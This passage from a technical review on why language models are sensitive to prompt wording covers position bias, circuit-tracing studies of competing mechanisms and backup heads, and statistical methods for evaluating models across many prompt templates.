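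*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask by itself favours early tokens. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and any tokens before it. After one layer, the second token's vector is half made up of the first token, and the third token's vector is an equal mix of all three. All three vectors now contain some of the first token, so its share of the third token's vector grows when the next layer averages them. After two layers, 61% of the third token's vector comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself.

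The residual stream works against this, because each position keeps its old vector and adds to it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include this effect and find that influence often follows a U-shape, high at both ends and low in the middle. The three-token example shows this too. If each layer mixes the old vector and the attention output half and half, the shares after two layers are:

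| Position | Attention only | With the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 32% |
| Second | 28% | 24% |
| Third | 11% | 44% |

These shares can determine whether the model answers correctly. Suppose three examples are weighted by the shares in the right-hand column. Each correct example adds its share to the margin of the right answer, and a false one subtracts twice its share. The margin is −0.64 + 0.24 + 0.44 = 0.04 if the false example comes first, 0.28 if it comes second, and −0.32 if it comes last, so the model errs only in the last case. These errors are entirely systematic, but they come from one process that weighs all the evidence in the same way, without a separate set of components for each rule.

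The theory describes a starting tendency that training can strengthen or reverse. Attention in a real model depends heavily on content, and the calculation treats attention weights as if they measured influence. Architecture alone cannot explain why Claude 3 Haiku preferred the last option while the Llama models preferred the first, since the mask and the residual stream each create the same bias in any standard transformer.

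### Telling position bias from competition

Since both accounts predict errors with a direction, direction alone cannot decide between them. An experiment has to vary position and content separately.

For operator induction, the simplest control is to replace the false example with one whose answer fits no operator, such as "4 ? 3 = 31", in the same position. This removes just as much correct evidence without supporting a rival rule. If accuracy fell as far as with "4 ? 3 = 12", the loss of a well-placed correct example would explain most of the drop. A much smaller drop would mean that support for the rival rule also lowers accuracy.

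Swapping the two rules would provide a second test. If only position matters, one multiplication among seven additions should have the same effect as one addition among seven multiplications in the same place. If the model has separate mechanisms for the two operators, and the one for addition is stronger, then a stray addition should lead the model to add more often than a stray multiplication leads it to multiply, whatever the position.

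If order effects come from a general position bias, the weight of each position should also carry over between tasks. A researcher could estimate the weights on operator induction and use them to predict which orders cause errors in the task with made-up words. A general bias would be enough to explain the errors if the predictions held up, but if each task needed its own weights, something about the content would have to be involved.

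The two kinds of head found by Jiao and colleagues allow a more direct test. Ablating a head that merely favours the second position should help when the false example is in that position. It should help less, or do harm, when the false example is elsewhere, because the head then carries good evidence. Ablating a head that promotes the false rule should help wherever the false example is. Averaging over all positions would obscure this difference.

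Premise order is harder to explain by position weights. In the logic problems without distracting rules, the proof needs all 12 rules, whatever order they are listed in. Reversing the list changes which rules are in the favoured positions, but the model must still use those in the weak ones, so a fixed preference for certain positions predicts little change. PaLM 2-L still lost 30 points. The relation between the order of the rules and the order of the proof steps matters here. The causal mask may contribute, because it limits what the model can work out while reading. A tendency to use the next rule on the list may also contribute. This tendency may be a separate mechanism that competes with a search for the rule that applies, but nobody has yet found the components of either.

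## Whether the competing components can be identified reliably

To explain prompt sensitivity by competing mechanisms, researchers must be able to find the same components on new prompts, and those components must have the same effect. In studies of knowledge conflicts, some "context heads", which favor the answer in the prompt over the one the model memorized, did the opposite when a coherent passage replaced a single false sentence.

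### One task, many circuits

The name-completion task mentioned earlier is a good place to look for stable components because researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other. A typical prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the correct continuation is "Kelly". In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) used 15 wordings of this task, each with the names in both orders, and 100 examples of each combination, for a total of 3,000 prompts. Swapping "Jack and Kelly" for "Kelly and Jack" in the first sentence does not change the meaning, so this is a fair test of how a harmless change affects the network.

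Their tracing method works backwards from the answer. It starts with the components that directly affect the correct name's logit. If one of these is an attention head, the method traces what made it attend to a particular token. A head attends strongly to an earlier token when the vector at the current position matches the vector at that token, and both vectors are sums of what earlier components wrote. The method splits the match into separate directions and treats what one component writes along one direction as a signal. It removes the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below 2.5 times an even share. With 15 tokens, an even share is about 0.067 and the threshold is about 0.167. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and the method repeats the search for the components that wrote them.

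The method takes only one run of the model, so it produces a separate circuit for every prompt. Franco and colleagues measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined elements that appear in only one of them. For example, two circuits with 200 elements each and 100 in common have a distance of 200/300, or 0.67.

The circuits formed families, but the families corresponded to different features of the prompt in each model. Distances in the table are scaled so that the average across all pairs of circuits in the same model is 1.

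| Model | What mainly separates the families | Distance within one name order | Distance within one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Name order | 0.96–0.98 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | Wording | 0.98–0.99 | 0.78–0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither, clearly | 0.98–1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |

The families are real, but explain little of the variation. Even in Pythia-160M, the circuits for two prompts with the same wording differ at least 78% as much as those for any two prompts. Most of the differences must come from the names, places and objects, or from the tracing itself. The measure is also very strict. GPT-2 Small has about 659,000 possible pairs of a connection and a signal, and an average circuit contains 224 of them, so two circuits could do the same job with quite different pairs. When Franco and colleagues compared only the heads and feed-forward layers, circuits from different families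 overlapped more.

In GPT-2 Small, head 9 in layer 9 copies the recipient's name to the output under both name orders, but it uses different signals to find the name. When the recipient comes second, as Kelly does above, four earlier heads mark the name as the second item of a pair, and head 9 uses that mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark doesn't help, and head 9 relies on more general signals about repeated structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals after reading texts that strongly activated them. Only 63% of the GPT-2 signals passed a test of whether their description fit, and only 31% did for Gemma-2 2B.

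The conference version of the study, by Franco and colleagues, found a similar pattern across four languages. The model reused components across languages, but the signals were often language-specific.

Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the two routes in GPT-2 are alternative ways to reach the right name rather than competing mechanisms. To learn about failures, researchers would have to trace prompts that the model got wrong and check whether, for instance, the "second item" signal was missing or the head had received a signal that favoured the other name.

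### Circuits that differ but do the same job

A difference between two circuits may also mean nothing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must continue with D. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three independent samples for each of four frequency ranges and a mixed control.

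The extraction method tests connections one at a time, replacing the activity on each with activity from a prompt in which random words replace the repeated part. If the output barely changes, it removes the connection permanently. The resulting circuits differed slightly more between common and rare words than between two samples from the same frequency range. A researcher who looked only at overlap might have concluded that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

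The transfer test contradicts this. The researchers started with the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, added the connections specific to one frequency range, and measured how much accuracy improved on that range and on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the range where they had found the added connections and by 73.3 points on the others. The second gain was 97% of the first, and this ratio was at least 81% in every model. Adding the same number of random connections improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

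A looser core, made of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts with common and rare words. In the same models, the output followed the swapped-in vector at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same range.

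Even three extractions from the same range produced different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three, although each circuit worked about equally well on the others' test data. The likely reason is redundancy. If a model has several routes for the same information, the extraction method has to keep one, and a tiny difference in the data can determine which.

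Individual heads were identified more consistently than connections. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that showed the typical attention pattern of induction heads were in the strict core. This result is encouraging for the competition account, whose proposed components are mostly heads.

A null result like this is informative only if the test can detect a real difference. The six small transformers described earlier, which copy after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, served as a check on the test. Copying depended on their attention heads and recall on their feed-forward layers. The connections specific to one of these rules did not help with the other (the average transfer ratio was −6%). Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, where 1 means identical.

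So the method can recognise separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that it might still miss competition that arises naturally in a large model. Their circuits also do not distinguish between token positions or between signals inside a component.

They also found a problem that affects much of the research on heads. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each chosen component, including connections that the extraction method rejected. Tested this way, the strict core scored between 22 and 85 points higher than it did with only the selected connections. An experiment on whole heads can therefore succeed without identifying the pathway that matters.

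### How the two findings fit together

The two studies changed different things, so their findings conflict only on the surface. One finds several mechanisms for one task, and the other finds one mechanism behind many circuits. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, so there was little reason to expect a second mechanism. Changing the order of the names, however, changes which clues identify the recipient, so a rule that selects the second name works in one order and fails in the other.

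Each study also omitted the other's main test. Franco and colleagues did not check whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look at the signals a head receives. Some of the families could therefore be the kind of harmless variation seen in the copying task.

A direct test of whether two prompt families use different mechanisms would keep only the signals from one family, replace everything else, and check whether the model still finds the recipient on prompts from the other family. This test is more likely to confirm the families in GPT-2 Small than those in Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 Small, the inputs to the main name-copying head pointed in opposing directions for the two name orders. In Pythia-160M, the prompts with "were working at the" and "were commuting to the" belong to different families, but their typical circuits mostly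 use the same heads to carry the same kind of signal. It would also be surprising if two such similar phrases needed different mechanisms.

Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to their function. The anchoring circuits overlapped heavily but did not always transfer, and the copying circuits were interchangeable despite overlapping far less.

### The same training can produce different rules

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, looked beyond a single trained model and asked whether training the same model again gives the same mechanism. They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on documents in an artificial language. Each document gives an item's value several times, later gives a new value once, and ends with a question about the current value. For example, a document might describe a door as red five times and then as blue once, so the correct answer is "blue".

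A model can answer correctly by choosing either the most recent value or the rarest one. Both rules give the same answer on every training document, so training favours neither. To separate them, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that "red" appeared once and "blue" five times, while "blue" remained the latest value and the right answer. If the edit makes the model more likely to answer "red", the model is favouring rare values. If the edit makes "red" less likely, the model is favouring repeated values. A model that used only recency would not shift consistently in either direction.

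They trained three models from different random starting points (seeds) in each of 25 settings, which varied the number of repetitions and the distance between the update and the question. All 75 models scored at least 99.9% on ordinary documents. But in 13 of the 25 settings, the share of edited documents that moved the model towards the rare value differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme setting, the three models moved that way on 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7% of documents. With 400 test documents, chance would account for only a few points of difference. Training only the first or only the last of these models would therefore have given clear but contradictory results.

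The preference could also change during training. One model moved towards the rare value on 34% of documents after 10,000 steps and on 86% after 12,000. Its accuracy was perfect at both points, and its training loss did not reflect the change either.

Other results did replicate. Early in training, many models used a shortcut, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. The more often the old value was repeated, the sooner they learned to look up the right item. With three repetitions this took about 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average, depending on the seed, and with eight it took about 700 to 1,200. The average preference for rare values also rose with repetition, from 48% of documents at three repetitions to 96% at twelve, then fell to 88% at sixteen. The effect of the training data was therefore fairly predictable on average, but not for any single model.

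### Consistency within a model and between models

This variation between seeds does not refute mechanism competition, which requires components to keep their roles across prompts only within a single trained model. A head in Llama-3.1-8B could signal the task on every prompt even if a second training run would have put the signal elsewhere or used a different one.

The variation limits what researchers can generalise. If recency beats repetition in one model, testing thousands more documents on that model cannot show whether the same would hold in a model from another training run. Researchers may also need to identify the components again in a new version of a commercial model, even if its benchmark scores have not changed.

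Liao and Liang's experiment also suggests why prompt sensitivity differs so much between models. In ordinary text, several cues usually point to the same answer, so different models can rely on different cues and perform equally well until a reordered or reworded prompt makes the cues disagree. That would fit the findings that the best template often differs between models, and that the same irrelevant prose increased copying in one Qwen3 model and reduced it in another. However, Liao and Liang used very small models and made their two cues agree perfectly. Cues in natural text sometimes disagree, which pushes training toward one of them, so real models may vary less.

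### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Even within one model, it is easy to claim too much for a head. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that researchers often treat as one:

- removing the head damages the task (necessity)
- a simple classifier can read the task from the head's output (decodability)
- putting the head's normal output back repairs the damage on the same prompt (repair)
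- moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model perform the original task there (transfer)

Transfer is the test most relevant to prompt sensitivity because it checks whether an attention head's output keeps its effect when the rest of the prompt changes.

Quirke applied these tests to three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Removing five heads from a Qwen model cut the log probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. For the most important of the five, restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. That head seemed to signal which calculation to do.

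Quirke then copied this head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The rise therefore had nothing to do with the type of calculation, and the head's output contained something more general about the prompt.

No head passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it examined heads individually or in small groups, so other parts of the network could still carry a portable instruction.

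Quirke also checked that this kind of intervention can succeed. Adding a function vector to a Qwen model raised its success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The main patching experiments on lexical task heads also used prompts that name no task, such as "Japan:", and supplying a missing task may be much easier than displacing one that the prompt already states.

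Still, the competition account does not require displacing a clear instruction. Prompt sensitivity mostly concerns cases where two answers are nearly tied, so a small effect should be enough to change the answer. A fairer experiment would move a head's output between two templates for the same question, one that leads to the right answer and one that does not, and compare the result with the kind of control Quirke used.

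### Backup heads

The backup heads mentioned earlier can badly mislead researchers who rely on ablation. In GPT-2 Small, three heads do most of the copying of the recipient's name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit margin of the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups along with the three main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

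A backup may do almost nothing while the main heads are working, so in the normal model it can look just like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the normal model and once with the main heads removed. They then rank heads by how much the effect has grown. The numbers here are invented and simplify their measure of the effect:

| Head | Effect of removing it, main heads working | Effect of removing it, main heads gone | Growth |
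|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Irrelevant | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Important in both cases | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If we pick one known backup and one other head at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model and 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead removed three unrelated heads whose loss did about as much damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The method also helped complete circuits in eight other models.

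Backup components make it hard to distinguish competition between mechanisms from diffuse instability. A researcher who removed the three main heads in GPT-2 would see the margin fall by only 11% and could conclude that no small set of heads was responsible. The components that produce the answer could also differ between prompts only because one template weakens the main heads and activates the backups. Researchers need to remove the likely backups too before they rule out a mechanism.

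### Counterweights that look like rivals

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain backup behaviour differently in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that seem to take over were already active, opposing the main component in proportion to its signal. When researchers remove the signal, the opposition also disappears, so these components appear to have started helping.

To test the idea, they changed the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of strengths λ, where 1 is normal, 0 carries no information about true or false, and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict.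 The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = a + bλ

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is −0.6 (invented values). In the normal model, the component contributes −0.4, so it pushes the model away from the right verdict. When the signal is removed, it contributes +0.2. Someone who saw only these two points would think that a backup had switched on. Measurements at intermediate signal strengths show whether the change is gradual.

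Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero; 52 of these opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. This split may not hold more widely, because the researchers picked components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three are unexplained, so some true backups may exist alongside the counterweights.

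This finding suggests that listing the components that lower the right answer's margin can misidentify competitors. Some of those listed may only suppress the right answer without promoting another, and the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 are a familiar example.

Weakening the main signal in steps would help distinguish a rival from a counterweight. For example, a rival and a counterweight might each contribute −0.4 in the normal model. If researchers halve the main signal, a rival with its own source of evidence should stay near −0.4, while the counterweight in the example above moves to −0.1.

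A component that counteracts the main one may make a model less sensitive to its prompt. If a new template lowers the main component's contribution by 1.0 but raises the counteracting component's by 0.4, the margin between the right and wrong answers falls by only 0.6. Removing the counteracting component because it seems to support the wrong answer could raise the margin on one prompt but make the model less consistent across many.

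### A standard of proof

Most of the evidence for competing components comes from explaining answers that researchers had already seen. With a thousand attention heads to choose from, it is not hard to find a few whose activity fits those answers. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers identified the components on one set of prompts, then used them to predict which new prompts the model would answer incorrectly and what wrong answers it would give.

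*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists better prediction among the aims of studying a model's internals, including prediction of bad behaviour that testing did not reveal. The closest attempt is *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), which identifies the mechanism a model uses to answer familiar prompts correctly, then checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on unfamiliar ones. Across five tasks, internal features with a causal role predicted correct answers more reliably than other features did, especially on unfamiliar prompts. But the method predicts only whether an answer will be right. An account based on competing mechanisms should also predict which wrong answer the model will give, because each competing mechanism supports a particular answer.

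To test this for prompt sensitivity, researchers could choose a few attention heads using half of the questions and half of the templates, and record which answer each head favours. They would then keep that list fixed and pair the remaining questions with the remaining templates. For each new pair, they would measure only the chosen heads and predict whether the answer will change and what it will become.

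The contributions of all the components add up to the logit margin, so a researcher who measures all of them has computed the model's answer instead of predicting it. A prediction is informative only if it relies on the prompt's wording alone or on a small number of components, preferably ones well before the final layer.

It also has to beat a simple competitor. Diffuse instability predicts that answers will change where the margin was already small, and that they will usually change to the runner-up. Suppose a new template changes 80 answers out of 1,000. A forecaster who picks the 80 smallest margins under the old template and always names the runner-up might get 30 of these changes exactly right. If the chosen heads also get 30, they have added nothing. If they get 55, and the same number of random heads do no better than the simple rule, the case for competition is strong. (These figures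 are invented.)

Prediction alone would not prove that the heads cause the errors. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that internal patterns can predict which rule a model will follow on new inputs even when the model does not use those patterns to follow it. Researchers would therefore need to intervene on the same heads, along with any backup heads, and show that this removes the predicted errors while preserving correct answers.

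None of the studies of competing components has passed this test on ordinary changes of format or wording. When researchers could name the wrong answer in advance, they had usually put it in the prompt themselves, as a false capital or a false example. Those tasks are a sensible place to try the method first because the competing answer is known. It is harder to test the method on an ordinary question in two equivalent templates, because researchers have to find out whether there is a competing answer and, if so, what it is.

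## What each view implies for evaluating models

An evaluator can measure prompt sensitivity without knowing its cause, but the right response depends on the cause. Testing more templates reduces some errors but not others, and it can make a misleading score look more precise.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

Suppose each template independently moves a model's accuracy up or down at random, with a standard deviation of σ. The average accuracy over n templates then has a standard error of σ/√n. If σ is 4 points, the standard error is 4 points with one template, 2 with four and 1 with sixteen.

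Templates that a language model wrote by rephrasing one original may not be independent, because they can share the original's quirks. If each template's effect has standard deviation σ and any two effects have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n templates is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below σ²ρ. With σ at 4 points and ρ at 0.25, the standard error stays above 2 points however many templates the evaluator adds.

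Diffuse instability is the easiest case for averaging. Gains and losses mostly cancel over a long test, so even one template can give a fair estimate of average accuracy. The evaluator should separately report how many answers change between templates.

Averaging over templates does not remove a scoring error that affects all of them. If a model is right 80% of the time and the scorer rejects a tenth of its correct answers, the average measured accuracy settles at 72%. Evaluators can correct this by reading a sample of the rejected replies and fixing the scorer, since in tests by Hua and colleagues, changing only the scorer removed most of the spread in Gemma-2's accuracy.

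*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the final score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies broke off early. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%.

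Using a language model as a judge adds another source of variation, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instruction can change its verdicts. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, although some wordings affected particular judges more than others. An evaluator who could make only one improvement there should add more judges rather than more wordings of the instruction.

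### When the mix of prompts decides the score

Averaging has a different problem if prompts fall into families that engage different mechanisms, because the average then depends on the share of prompts from each family. Suppose Model A scores 90% on one family and 50% on another. A test with 80% of its prompts from the first family gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, while a test with 20% from the first family gives 58%.

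Adding more prompts in the same mix narrows the confidence interval around 82% but does not close this gap. If an evaluator draws 100 templates at random from a pool with the 80/20 mix, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 85%. The estimate is good for users whose prompts have the same mix, but it is 24 points too high for users with the opposite mix.

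The mix can also determine which of two models looks better. Model B is steadier, scoring 75% on the first family and 70% on the second.

| Share of prompts from the first family | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 74% |
| 57% | 73% | 73% |
| 20% | 58% | 71% |

Model A leads if more than about 57% of the prompts come from the first family. Two careful evaluators could therefore each use hundreds of templates and still publish opposite rankings, because they drew different shares of their prompts from that family.

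Which model is more sensitive can depend on the type of prompt change. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrases hurt GPT-5 more than Claude Opus 4.5, but stray characters around the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points and Opus's by 1.9. The type of change also affected how much the ranking of the six open models shifted. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 after the researchers added quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and 0.87 to 0.91 after they split words or added spaces around punctuation.

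The gaps can be much larger when the families are different arrangements of the same material, like the long lists that Chen and colleagues rearranged. A test that shuffles the list will rarely produce an extreme arrangement, but a company that exports its customer reviews sorted by rating will always produce one.

These differences do not prove that each family of templates has its own mechanism, since a single position bias could cause the gaps between arrangements. Either way, an evaluator has to account for the mix of families in the test. Understanding the mechanisms that separate the families would help the evaluator tell which one a new template belongs to.

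Until then, evaluators can group prompts into families by visible features, report a score for each family and let users apply their own weights. Zhou and colleagues organise their logic tests this way, with 20 kinds of rewriting in four families that change the form of a statement, its symbols, the set of premises or the conclusion. Models were particularly sensitive to changes in the symbols and the conclusion, which a single average would have hidden. Grouping by visible features is only a guess about what affects the model, so it is worth checking that scores differ more between families than within them.

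### Best, average and worst prompts

A single average does not suit every purpose, even over the right mix of prompts. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) proposed different measures for different users in *State of What Art?*. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and question. Most of those models are now obsolete, but the measures still apply.

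Maximum performance is the accuracy under a model's best template. It suits a developer who will put every user's input into one fixed template and can choose that template in advance. Average performance is the mean over all templates and suits a company describing a new model. A combined score rewards models that are both capable and steady:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

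On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had one of the two highest maximums, 0.74, but an average of only 0.17. Its combined score was therefore 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A developer who had found the right template might reasonably have chosen this model, while a chatbot company should have avoided it.

The combined score still depends on the mix of prompts. Of the invented models above, Model A scores higher, 0.83 to 0.74, when 80% of the prompts come from the first family, but Model B scores higher, 0.72 to 0.61, when only 20% do. Model A has the higher maximum in both cases because the maximum doesn't depend on how common each family is.

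Maximum performance is also biased upward. Mizrahi and colleagues tested each template on 100 questions, so a template with a true accuracy of 50% has a sampling error of about 5 points. If 240 such templates had independent errors, the highest score would be about 64%. Templates tested on the same questions share part of their error, which reduces the bias. Testing the chosen template on new questions, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise, removes the bias.

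Reporting a model's score on its worst prompt addresses the opposite concern, that an ordinary user may happen on a bad phrasing. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each of their realistic requests and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's own. For each request, they recorded the model's lowest and highest estimated chance of winning across the original and its paraphrases, then averaged each figure over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% on its worst versions, 54.9% on its best and 29.2% on average.

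The 9.4% figure scores the model on the least favourable wording of every request, so no user would experience it as an overall success rate. The score on the worst single template is a milder measure. If a model gets half the questions right under one template and only the other half right under another, it scores 50% on its worst template but zero on the worst wording of each question.

Randomness also pulls the worst score down. Suppose wording has no effect and each reply wins 30% of the time. The chance that all 11 replies win is close to zero, so the worst score is about 0%. The chance that at least one wins is 98%, which is the best score. Cao and colleagues used estimated probabilities of winning instead of wins and losses, which makes the effect less extreme. A worst-prompt score should still come with a baseline in which the evaluator runs one wording 11 times and takes the lowest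 result.

Evaluators cannot save effort by testing a standard list of bad prompts, because the worst wording of a request varies between models. In a study of seven models, the Llama models all shared the same worst wording only about 2% of the time, and all seven models almost never did. The worst wording also could not be predicted well from the model's hidden states or from the probability the model assigned to the prompt's text.

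### Estimating the full range from a few tests

A distribution of scores across templates contains more information than any one of these measures, but running every question under every template is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that fills in most of the results by statistical estimation. It borrows a model from educational testing:

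P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ describes how favourable a template is and β how difficult a question is. If θ is 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance with β = 2. A less favourable template with θ = 0 lowers these chances to 50% and 12%.

To use the method, an evaluator:

1. picks a small set of template–question pairs, keeping the number of tests per template and per question as even as possible
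2. runs those pairs and fits θ and β to the results
3. estimates each template's accuracy from its observed results and the predicted probabilities for the questions it skipped
4. sorts the estimates and reads off the median, the 5th percentile and any other quantile of interest

Some versions also use features of the template's text, so that results for one template help estimate performance on similar ones. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated quantiles across 100 templates with about as many evaluations as running two templates in full. Estimating the extremes, including performance on the worst prompts, usually took more tests than estimating the median.

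They also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, each model's score varied little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. Scattered changes in individual answers could account for a good part of this gap. If 25 questions in a 250-question subject were coin tosses under every template, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1 point across templates, and the best and worst of 100 templates would differ by about 5 points.

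PromptEval's formula assumes that a favourable template helps on every question, so it cannot represent a template that helps on negated questions and hurts on the rest. Such effects matter for explaining prompt sensitivity. The estimated average for that template may still be accurate, because the errors can cancel, but the predictions for individual questions will be poor.

The results also apply only to the evaluator's pool of templates. In the two-family example, Model A's median is 90% with the 80/20 mix and 50% with the 20/80 mix. However, the full distribution would show two separate clusters of scores, so the evaluator could see that the average combines two different kinds of result.

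### Splitting the variance before spending the budget

More recent methods estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. Wang separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The framework in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* adds prompts, judges and the interactions between them. For a single model with a fixed scorer, a simplified version is

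variance of the average score = Q/N + T/V + I/(NV) + S/(NVR)

N is the number of questions, V is the number of templates, and R is the number of repeated runs. Q is the variance between questions, T is the variance between template averages, I is the variance from templates that help on some questions and hurt on others, and S is the variance between repeated runs. A small pilot study provides estimates of all four variances.

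The table compares three ways to use three times the original budget, assuming invented values of 0.10 for Q, 0.0004 for T, 0.05 for I and 0.03 for S.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one template, one run | 2.4 points |
| Three runs instead of one | 2.4 points |
| 3,000 questions instead of 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| Three templates instead of one | 1.6 points |

Adding prompt templates is the most efficient use of the budget here, but not everywhere. On MMLU, differences between questions were the largest source of variation, so the method added questions until it had used all 200 available and only then added prompts. With larger budgets, its error was about half that of a design that used one prompt. Running each question three times with one prompt was the least efficient choice at every budget.

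Confidence intervals that ignore differences between judges and prompt wordings can become less reliable as the data grow. In one test, language models replaced the human voters on Chatbot Arena, who choose between two models' replies. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five wordings. With one judge and one wording, a nominal 95% interval contained the target only 78% of the time at 2,000 matches, because it had narrowed around the average for that one combination. Intervals that allowed for differences between judges and wordings contained the target at least 95% of the time.

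The prompt's share of variance depends partly on whether it is calculated for single answers or for an average over several prompts. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance in single answers on MMLU to changes in the prompt. The other analysis's figure of 2.7% describes the average over a whole test with four prompts. For example, if stable differences between questions contribute 0.10 to the variance and changes from template to template contribute 0.08, the templates' share is 44% for single answers. Averaging each question over four templates cuts the templates' contribution to 0.02 and their share to 17%. The rest of the gap between the two published figures probably comes from the harsher changes that Romanou and colleagues made, such as typos, and from the run-to-run noise that their figure includes.

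Comparing two models takes less data if both answer the same questions under the same templates, because difficulties that affect both cancel out. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.8 for independent tests. Sharing templates helps less than sharing questions if the two models score best with different templates, as models often do.

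All these calculations treat templates as interchangeable draws from one population. *Hidden Measurement Error* therefore requires prompt variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Prompts that differ in any of these belong in separate groups with separate results. Even prompts that meet these requirements may belong to different families, and a correct interval for their average would then describe a mix of families that no particular user has.

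The problem extends to AI agents, which run inside programs that supply their instructions and tools. A reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on command-line tasks, covered 17 models and six of these programs. The published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of program, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. A company that has already chosen its program needs the scores for that program rather than the wider intervals.

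In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy beyond it, and separates variance between questions from variance within them. Evaluators could apply the first distinction to prompts by stating whether a score describes only the templates they used or a wider population of templates. They could also publish the templates and explain how they chose them.

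### What measurements inside the model could add

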